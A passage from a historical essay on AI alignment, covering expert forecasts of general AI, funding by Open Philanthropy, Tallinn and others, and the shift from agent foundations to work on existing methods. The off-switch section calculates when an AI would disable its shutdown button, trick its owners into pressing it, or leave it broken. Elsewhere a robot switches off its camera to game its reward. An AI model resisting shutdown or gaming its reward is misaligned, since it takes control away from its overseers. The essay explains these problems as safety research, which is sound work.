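The research group Epoch AI later built a similar model, the Direct Approach, which uses "scaling laws" (the regular relationship between a model's training computation and its performance) instead of comparisons with brains and evolution. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its standard settings give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050. Epoch's staff do not treat this as their overall view, because the settings only extrapolate past trends.

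### What people in the field expected

The best early record of what alignment researchers believed, which surveys of AI researchers don't show, comes from an exercise Ord ran at FHI in 2017. He asked well-known staff members other than Bostrom to draw curves showing how likely general AI was by each year, without seeing one another's curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

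The middle of these medians is 2034, 17 years after the exercise. Machine-learning authors surveyed a year earlier had expected to wait 45 years. The survey's demanding definition explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Ord, whose own median was one of the three at 2034, published the figures years later, while defending his Oxford colleagues against the charge that they had expected general AI too late. But he took the figures from curves drawn in 2017, so hindsight can't have changed the forecasts.

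The forecasts also suggest that opinion at FHI changed quickly. Most of the colleagues Cotton-Barratt had asked for his 2015 paper probably thought general AI was more than 20 years away, as Ord did in 2014. In 2017, six of the eight median forecasts were within 20 years. The two groups at FHI may have included different people, but a change around that time is plausible. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing that general AI might be only five years away. MIRI's leaders also grew more concerned in 2017.

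In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how far away general AI was. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. Most expected it in less than ten years, but one expected it to take 52. MIRI added that general AI no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more years away.

In February 2026, people who lead or influence work on existential risk answered a questionnaire before a private meeting. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median forecast for AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. Several said they would have given an earlier date if the question had left out physical work.

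All these groups are self-selected. Someone who thinks general AI is a century away is less likely to take a job at MIRI or be invited to such a meeting, so the groups' medians are poor evidence of when general AI will arrive. This doesn't matter for a history of what the field's members believed.

### Forecasts in 2026

Some outside experts still expect a wait of decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May poll of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The poll defined general AI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before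 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The "if" makes these dates look earlier than they are. If the chance of general AI by 2100 is 80 per cent, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent and would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s. The question also asked for the year in which most of the panel would *agree* that general AI exists, which could be later than the year it arrives. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. After criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, because of how it had presented one of them.

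Some of the panel's short-term forecasts were already out of date before the poll closed. The institute asked about "time horizons", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the poll ended, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

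Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

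Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well, so short-term accuracy doesn't settle which group is right about general AI. They disagree mainly about what will follow once AI systems do well on tests.

The shortest published timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which the authors considered the most likely year, though their median estimates were later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by April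 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance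 of this happening before 2029.

They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only about a 20 per cent chance of general AI by 2039, even though the institute's standard for general AI was no higher. The poll took place six months before METR's assessment, but six months of news can hardly explain such a large difference.

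The November forecast warrants caution. Lifland and colleagues wrote it quickly and warned of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of the acceleration they now inferred from METR's figures. METR thought much of the evidence could be read in several ways. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the published version.

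METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, supports both sides. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models were rapidly improving at skills that AI research needs, and that their progress was getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and the new chart, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially. But models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful. An automated researcher would need that kind of judgement. It is also unclear how long a time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead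 (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave as a reason to look for other measures.

### Who thought general AI was remote

Each row of the table gives the date by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, according to a group or model, except the first, which gives the median vote, and the last, which gives the year the forecasters thought likely.

| Asked | Who or what | Milestone | Date | Years away |
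|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 123 voters at AI@50 | Simulates every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | Over 50 |
| 2009 | 21 people at a general AI conference | Nobel-level research | 2045 | 36 |
| 2011 | 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
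| 2012–13 | 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors | Same | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| 2017 | 8 FHI staff | General AI | 2034 | 17 |
| 2020 | Cotra's model | Transformative AI | About 2050 | 30 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 | Cotra's revised view | Transformative AI | About 2040 | 18 |
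| 2023 | 1,714 machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 24 |
| 2023 | Most MIRI researchers | General AI | About 2032 | 9 |
| Early 2026 | 59 people working on existential risk | Over 90% of jobs | 2033 | 7 |
| Mid-2026 | Forecasting Research Institute experts | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| Late 2026 | AI Futures Project authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | About 1 |

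Sceptics have long complained that general AI is always about twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a large collection of past predictions and found that they cluster 15 to 25 years ahead. If people choose such dates out of habit, the dates are poor evidence of when general AI will arrive, but they are still evidence of how far away it seemed.

The more recent answers from people in the field don't follow that pattern. The FHI staff of 2017, the MIRI researchers of 2023 and the existential-risk group of 2026 all gave dates between 2032 and 2034, so the expected wait fell from 17 years to 7. However, these were different people answering somewhat different questions.

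The AI profession continued to see general AI as remote for much longer than people working on alignment did. At FHI, views changed between about 2015 and 2017. Cotra's model still put transformative AI 30 years away in 2020, and she shortened that to 18 years in 2022. Machine-learning researchers did not greatly revise their forecasts until 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A historian who relied on surveys of the profession would therefore date the change at FHI at least six years too late.

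The evidence is weakest for 2003 to 2010, when alignment was becoming a subject of its own, because nobody polled the few people working on it. The founders had expected superhuman AI within about two decades when they started. The nearest later evidence, from meetings in 2009 and 2011, suggests a wait of 35 to 40 years. That is a long time to plan research for, but a 30-year-old could expect to live to see it. Medians also don't show how likely people thought an early arrival was. The typical respondent in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a one in ten chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, about ten years after the poll.

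## Who paid for the field, and what funders believed

Until about 2015, alignment research depended on a few rich individuals. *Timeline of AI safety* names the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, as key funders of the early organisations. They were funding a very small field. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) gave MIRI's 2009 budget as $541,080 and complained that a theft had cost it $118,803 that year. At the time, Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He later led Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

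In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run MIRI, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. He wrote that MIRI lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser because donors kept giving anyway. When Muehlhauser became director and phoned MIRI's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

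Thiel may not have shared MIRI's beliefs. Karnofsky, who had heard him speak at Singularity Summits, thought Thiel disagreed with MIRI. Thiel seemed to welcome faster innovation of every kind, while MIRI expected general AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suspected that Thiel gave because he liked the Summit or wanted more interest in ambitious technology. Thiel appears to have stopped giving in this area after 2015.

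When Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed MIRI, Tallinn wanted it to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down a general AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He granted that nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue, and compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. So at least one of the two main early donors, Tallinn, was willing to fund research without knowing when it would be needed.

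FHI had a more conventional start. James Martin, a British writer on information technology, paid for a new school at Oxford to study the century's largest problems, and FHI opened in 2005 as part of it. By FHI's own account, in 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of donors. By then its subject attracted far more money than it had in 2005.

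### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. That year he met several people who later became effective altruists. They referred him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and told him that AI was an especially important existential risk. When he tried such arguments on his friends, they generally found them crazy but hard to refute.

A GiveWell blog post (2010) gave his opinion that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the topic. But he didn't think MIRI was a good use of a donor's money, and he gave three main reasons in a long post in 2012.

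First, Karnofsky thought MIRI's plan would fail even if MIRI carried it out well. Even if MIRI designed a Friendly AI, proved the design safe and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the proof, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome at over 90 per cent. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

His second objection was that MIRI ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then takes it, whereas a tool only shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route. Karnofsky saw no reason why general AI couldn't work like Google Maps. It would be much safer than an agent, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

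The third was that MIRI's scenario required too many specific things to be true. In one alternative he described, less general AI would change the world so much beforehand that any theory of friendliness worked out in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

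Karnofsky raised timelines only in a list of lesser objections. He understood MIRI to expect general AI in 20 to 100 years, and remarked that it might not be imminent enough to matter. But he added that if those had been his only objections, he would have thought MIRI's scenario likely enough to justify investment. His third objection does depend partly on timelines, since a longer wait gives other technology more time to make early work obsolete.

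The size of the future did not persuade him either. Supporters often told him that MIRI deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", in which somebody gives in to an absurd demand because the promised reward is enormous. He noted that MIRI's leaders rejected the argument too. In a later reply to them, he also denied that reducing existential risk should dominate the decisions of anyone who cares impartially about humanity.

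Even so, he thought existential risk was a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He advised donors who cared only about existential risk to put their money into a fund and wait for better organisations, since giving it to MIRI might harm MIRI's own cause. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or that MIRI had not answered them clearly in writing.

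### Puerto Rico and the change of mind

Four years later, Karnofsky explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* why he had become an advocate. The most important change was in his view of experts. In 2012 he had assumed computer scientists ignored MIRI because they knew of strong arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more of them, he began to think most had never considered the question or feared looking unserious.

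Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and found it much like MIRI's arguments but clearer. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted wide praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem of aligning AI with human values. The critics Karnofsky read didn't convince him. None of them used his own distinction between tools and agents, so he stopped believing that the distinction explained the experts' silence.

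Karnofsky then waited for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people worried about existential risk. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the institute in 2014. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed the conference was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the meeting satisfied him that the experts had no hidden counterarguments. By early 2015 he regarded misaligned AI as a real risk.

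Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research that year, which briefly made Karnofsky wonder whether his involvement was still needed. Open Philanthropy eventually added money to the grant programme, on condition that technical experts choose the recipients. Although it had some reservations about the institute's plans, it also gave $100,000 for general support.

Other things influenced him too. Progress in deep learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see how an AI system reached its conclusions. MIRI had become better organised. He had also found that staff at MIRI and FHI generally argued for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 per cent rather than infinitesimal ones. He lived with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and admitted that his changing social circle had played a part, though a relatively minor one.

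Karnofsky says he came to expect shorter timelines during 2015, after he had accepted that the risk was real, so shorter timelines can't have been why he accepted the risk. They did affect Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a major priority in 2016.

In May of that year Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, though he thought it could quite plausibly take more than a century. If he had thought the 20-year chance negligible, he would still have considered AI important enough to be one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he would have given it lower priority. He had also given weight to a doubt like Andrew Ng's about whether early research was useful. It worried him less once he took seriously the possibility that AI would arrive within 20 years, and once researchers had shown him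 technical problems they could work on immediately.

The value of the far future is less prominent in Karnofsky's case than a reader of Bostrom might expect, and someone who cared only about the next two generations could have accepted most of it. Karnofsky reasoned in terms of expected value and wrote that misuse of AI could have permanent effects on the whole world. But he relied on a 10 per cent chance of something comparable to the Industrial Revolution, without multiplying it by the number of people who might ever live.

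Karnofsky's evidence about experts was weaker than his change of mind suggests. Before committing, Open Philanthropy's staff spoke with 25 of the 35 AI researchers they approached. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but some well-known researchers whom they suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same problem. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

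### The grants to MIRI and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, for $500,000. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest ever, though one donor had given more. Open Philanthropy was much less enthusiastic. After an unusually thorough review, it had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

MIRI submitted five results to Open Philanthropy. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, so short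 timelines weakened the case for funding MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly to recognize its early writing on alignment and partly as a hedge, since so few people were qualified to judge the research.

A year later Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. A machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding had written a very positive review of one of MIRI's results. Open Philanthropy had also already made several other grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

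The biggest grant went to OpenAI, a company-like nonprofit that was itself trying to build advanced AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that this was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI had asked for safety research funding, and Open Philanthropy had proposed general support and a partnership instead.

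Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) ties the size of the grant to timelines. The funder reasoned that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's argument for preparing for the less likely early date. The funder also doubted that anyone could plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be in a position to react to events.

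The same page discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The stated reasons may still be true, but these ties gave Karnofsky other reasons to trust OpenAI, which makes it harder to tell how much the stated ones mattered.

### How much money, and how many people

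The table lists some of the larger or better-documented sums. The last column shows each sum divided evenly over the years it was meant to cover.

| Year | From | To | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | $10 million |
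| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2.65 million | $1.3 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million | $11 million |
| 2021 | Tallinn | Various, many in AI safety | $15–20 million | $15–20 million |

Any yearly total for the field's funding depends heavily on which grants one counts and how one divides them between years. Open Philanthropy's four grants from 2017 and 2019 were meant to last for several years, and spreading the money evenly gives about $24 million for 2019. That total includes money for OpenAI, which spent most of its effort on making AI more capable, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies policy. Without those two organizations, the total for 2019 is $2.6 million. Counting each of the four grants in full in the year of the award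 gives about $34 million for 2017, nothing for 2018 and about $58 million for 2019.

Much of the growth also came from cryptocurrency. People who had got rich from it gave to MIRI in 2017, and Tallinn's giving rose in 2021 mostly because the price of Ethereum did. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the exchange FTX, became another funder of AI safety. The team behind FTX and its sister firm Alameda also led a large investment in Anthropic. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did the fund, leaving the projects it had started in doubt. These swings in funding did not reflect changes in how worried people were.

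By May 2024 Open Philanthropy listed more than 240 grants for risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving (2025), as the foundation is now called, says it has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away over $4 billion. It also directed $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in about the first ten months of 2025. These dollar totals cover every cause from malaria to farm animals, so they are upper limits on what it spent on AI.

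Grant records allow a rough estimate of how many researchers donors supported. In 2016 MIRI expected a budget of $3 to $4 million to pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, along with office staff and security. That is between about $180,000 and $310,000 per researcher. At those rates, Tallinn's gifts in 2021 could have supported between 50 and 110 researchers if all the money had gone to groups like MIRI, but some went elsewhere, so the true number was lower. This method leaves out safety researchers employed by AI companies, so it is less useful for later years, when companies had large teams of their own.

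### Yudkowsky's complaint

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), published on 20 December 2025, accused Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists at Oxford of letting two bad forecasts determine where the field's money went: that general AI was at least 30 years away, and that the chance of it ruining humanity was at most 10 per cent. Yudkowsky's examples were Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk at about 5 per cent. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that both works were representative, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted funding.

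Yudkowsky asked to be corrected if he was wrong. He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT's release, somebody with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of ruin had controlled substantial funds, or that Open Philanthropy had promoted such views in public. Evidence that people inside the foundation had held or discussed other views wasn't enough.

Ord answered by citing forecasts his FHI colleagues had made in 2017, which had a median of 17 years. MacAskill said his own timelines had been wrong, but that nobody should treat his views as representative of Oxford. As he remembered it, close advisers to Open Philanthropy expected general AI in 10 to 20 years, and people around the foundation generally expected it sooner than Cotra's model predicted. These replies are good evidence against the claim about what people at Oxford believed, but they don't show who decided on grants.

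Barnett objected that Cotra had forecast something much more extreme than general AI. Her "transformative AI" would make the world economy grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for that, and his own was 2045. If he is right, a 30-year median for Cotra's milestone was compatible with a much shorter median for general AI. Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that it was too early to call the forecasts bad, because neither general AI nor the ruin had happened.

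Cotton-Barratt agreed that beliefs had differed from Yudkowsky's in roughly the way he described, though he thought Yudkowsky overstated it. He had seen the two reports as honest attempts to set out reasoning for others to criticise, and thought this mattered more than the fact that the authors worked for a big funder. Yudkowsky replied that the authors had been earnest but had failed to see how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends.

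A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI said they wanted to take short timelines seriously. The advisers insisted on confidentiality because they feared that other actors would hear that AI was important and join in without hearing that it was dangerous. If this is accurate, the advisers' views were closer to Yudkowsky's than he supposed, but the confidentiality made it harder for the public to learn of them, which was part of his complaint.

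The foundation's records are evidence against Yudkowsky's view of its timelines. Cotra's model can't have guided the grants of 2016 to 2019, because it didn't exist yet. The stated case for the OpenAI grant, by far the largest of them until 2019, gave special weight to the possibility of AI arriving within 20 years. Yudkowsky had said beforehand that conceding a 10 per cent chance by 2036 would not impress him, and Karnofsky had published exactly that figure in 2016. But the foundation did more than concede the possibility. It spent $30 million acting on it, even if most of the people involved thought a later date more likely. Yudkowsky may think the money did harm, but that is a separate question.

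Yudkowsky's claim about ruin is better supported. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that a catastrophic accident did not seem very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take, and the review of MIRI described MIRI's probability of catastrophe as unusually high. Muehlhauser, who went from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, was one exception. He wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his personal view since 2010 had been closer to the starkest warnings about building superintelligence. Even Ord's 10 per cent falls within the range Yudkowsky objects to, though Ord's figure would have been higher if it had not allowed for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence within the century.

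Sorting the grants by how soon they were likely to produce results, and checking whether the mix changed after Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, could settle part of this. But a grants database leaves out projects the foundation turned down and projects nobody proposed because staff had told them what to assume. Yudkowsky's recollection of what staff told MIRI concerns that kind of influence, and only letters, minutes or people who were present could confirm it.

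### What funders called the work

Funders' names for this work have changed more than the work itself. Open Philanthropy filed its AI grants under "global catastrophic risks" from the start, in 2014 and 2015, before MacAskill had proposed the word "longtermism". In the early 2020s it called this side of its giving "longtermism", then went back to the older name. In 2025, the site menu above *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) listed AI under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

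Other funders chose names that refer more plainly to the future. Effective altruists set up the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017, Tallinn has given money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and FTX had its Future Fund. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky preferred "transformative AI" to "superintelligence" because it covered more kinds of system.

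The older label fits more donors than "longtermism", since even someone with a person-affecting view can fund work to prevent a global catastrophe. Readers can therefore infer little from the label about whether a particular grant-maker was thinking about the next thirty years or the next billion.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, a year and a half after Karnofsky left. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that the organisation had begun to work with many donors, that outsiders mistook it for Tuna and Moskovitz's private foundation or confused it with better-known organisations, and that it no longer published enough of its deliberations to justify the word "open". None of these reasons concerned AI or the far future. Coefficient Giving's programmes became funds that other donors could join.

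In announcing the change, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the foundation had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. The date is right, since the foundation helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's grants that year, but "jumpstarted" is generous. In its own 2016 review, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did.

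## How research agendas changed as general AI drew nearer

Research agendas are indirect evidence of how long the field thought it had, because people usually take on problems they expect to have time to make progress on. In 2013 MIRI was starting mathematical research that had no deadline. By late 2023 it was putting most of its hope in persuading governments to halt AI development, and many other alignment researchers were running experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots. General AI had come to seem much closer in those ten years, but researchers had also gained AI systems worth experimenting on.

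### From Friendly AI to alignment

The name Friendly AI went out of use around 2014. Stuart Russell had begun writing about aligning machines' values with people's, and MIRI's Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein titled their 2014 research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

"Friendly" suggests a machine with a pleasant character, a picture Yudkowsky had warned against in 2008. "Alignment" describes how a machine's goals relate to someone else's. The word fits a weak system as well as a superintelligence, which let many people with no interest in superintelligence later use it for their own work.

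### Agent foundations and the off switch

Soares and Fallenstein's plan was for research in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and goals, which MIRI had made its main work in 2013. Soares said the question guiding this research was what MIRI would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", as Ngo (2026) recalls in *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field's last decade. For example, researchers could assume that the machine had unlimited computing power and see which difficulties remained.

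MIRI wanted to understand what it would mean for a machine to have the right goals. Chess shows why that might help. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. Nobody could build such a machine, but Shannon had made clear what a practical program would have to approximate. A computer beat the world champion in 1997.

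One of its problems was how to design a machine that lets people switch it off. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a task and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. There is a 20 per cent chance that its owners will press the off button before it finishes. Disabling the button costs the AI one point in time and effort, and so does tricking the owners into pressing it. If the AI gets *s* points for being switched off, its expected scores are

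- 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × *s* for leaving the button alone
- 10 − 1 = 9 for disabling it
- *s* − 1 for getting itself switched off

| Points for being switched off (*s*) | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Get itself switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 11 | 9 | 14 |

If the AI gets no points for being switched off, it disables the button, because it can't finish the task once it is off. It does this even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. If it gets 15 points, it tricks its owners into switching it off. If it gets 10, it leaves the button alone, which looks like a solution.

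Suppose the button breaks, and repairing it costs one point. The AI is sure of its 10 points if the button stays broken and would expect only 9 if it made the repair, so it leaves its owners without an off switch. Setting *s* above 15 would make the repair worthwhile, but the AI would then rather get itself switched off. No value of *s* makes the AI maintain the button without interfering with its use.

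In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong studied more sophisticated schemes for making a machine "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. None of the schemes did everything the researchers wanted, and they described this "simple problem" as wide open.

The calculation with the button assumes only that the machine picks the action with the highest expected score, so it doesn't depend on what the machine is made of. This made theory attractive to people who didn't know how general AI would work. Agent foundations also answers Andrew Ng's doubts about early research more directly than Russell's asteroid analogy does. But a real system may not choose its actions by maximising a score, in which case the result may not apply to it.

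MIRI's leaders thought that nobody could safely build a superintelligence, however soon it came, without the kind of understanding that agent foundations research sought. So although this research suits a long wait for superintelligence, MIRI's choice of it doesn't prove that MIRI expected one.

The tone of an agenda can also mislead. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published research priorities that included the off-switch problem and called work on it "tractable and useful". In *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger reproduces an email he wrote about them as a master's student in Montreal. He thought the document conveyed too little urgency, probably to win wider support, and he considered political change an even bigger priority than research. His email drew 66 replies in one of the world's leading deep-learning groups, eleven of them from his supervisor, Yoshua Bengio. At the time, Bengio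 blamed such worries on too much science fiction, but he later became a prominent advocate of taking them seriously.

### The turn to existing methods

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot for most of its examples. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking vases. If it gets its reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from limited supervision. It shouldn't experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

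"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Dario Amodei and colleagues, argued that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Its case did not rest on the far future, so an engineer who cared only about next year's products had reason to read it. A robot that switches off its camera nevertheless has much in common with a machine that disables its off button, because in both cases interfering with human control is easier than doing what people wanted.

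The paper's omissions are poor evidence of what motivated it. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had written several papers on agent foundations. The paper was written for machine-learning researchers, many of whom disliked talk of superintelligence.

Christiano made the more ambitious case for existing methods in a 2016 post on "prosaic" AI alignment. By prosaic AI he meant general AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. According to Ngo, Christiano was arguing with two groups. One thought, like Ng, that nobody could do meaningful work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. The other, which included people at MIRI, thought that aligning a prosaic general AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that researchers should find out by trying. Ngo thinks Christiano overlooked the possibility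 that people might build general AI without understanding intelligence but need that understanding to align it.

The prosaic approach suits short timelines because a new theory of intelligence would take time to discover and more time to put into practice. The sooner general AI arrives, the more likely it is to come from existing methods. Someone who expects a long wait could therefore still work on prosaic alignment in case the wait is short. Cotton-Barratt had recommended much the same in 2015.

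Some of the people who made the turn did expect general AI soon. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long private document arguing that existing methods would lead to general AI with enough computing power. In 2019 Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, estimated in a talk to colleagues that general AI was about six years away. Ngo, who worked there, remembers almost nobody agreeing except Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. He says Amodei and Leike were right that progress would be faster than nearly everyone thought, but wrong to expect general AI by now.

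### Learning from human feedback

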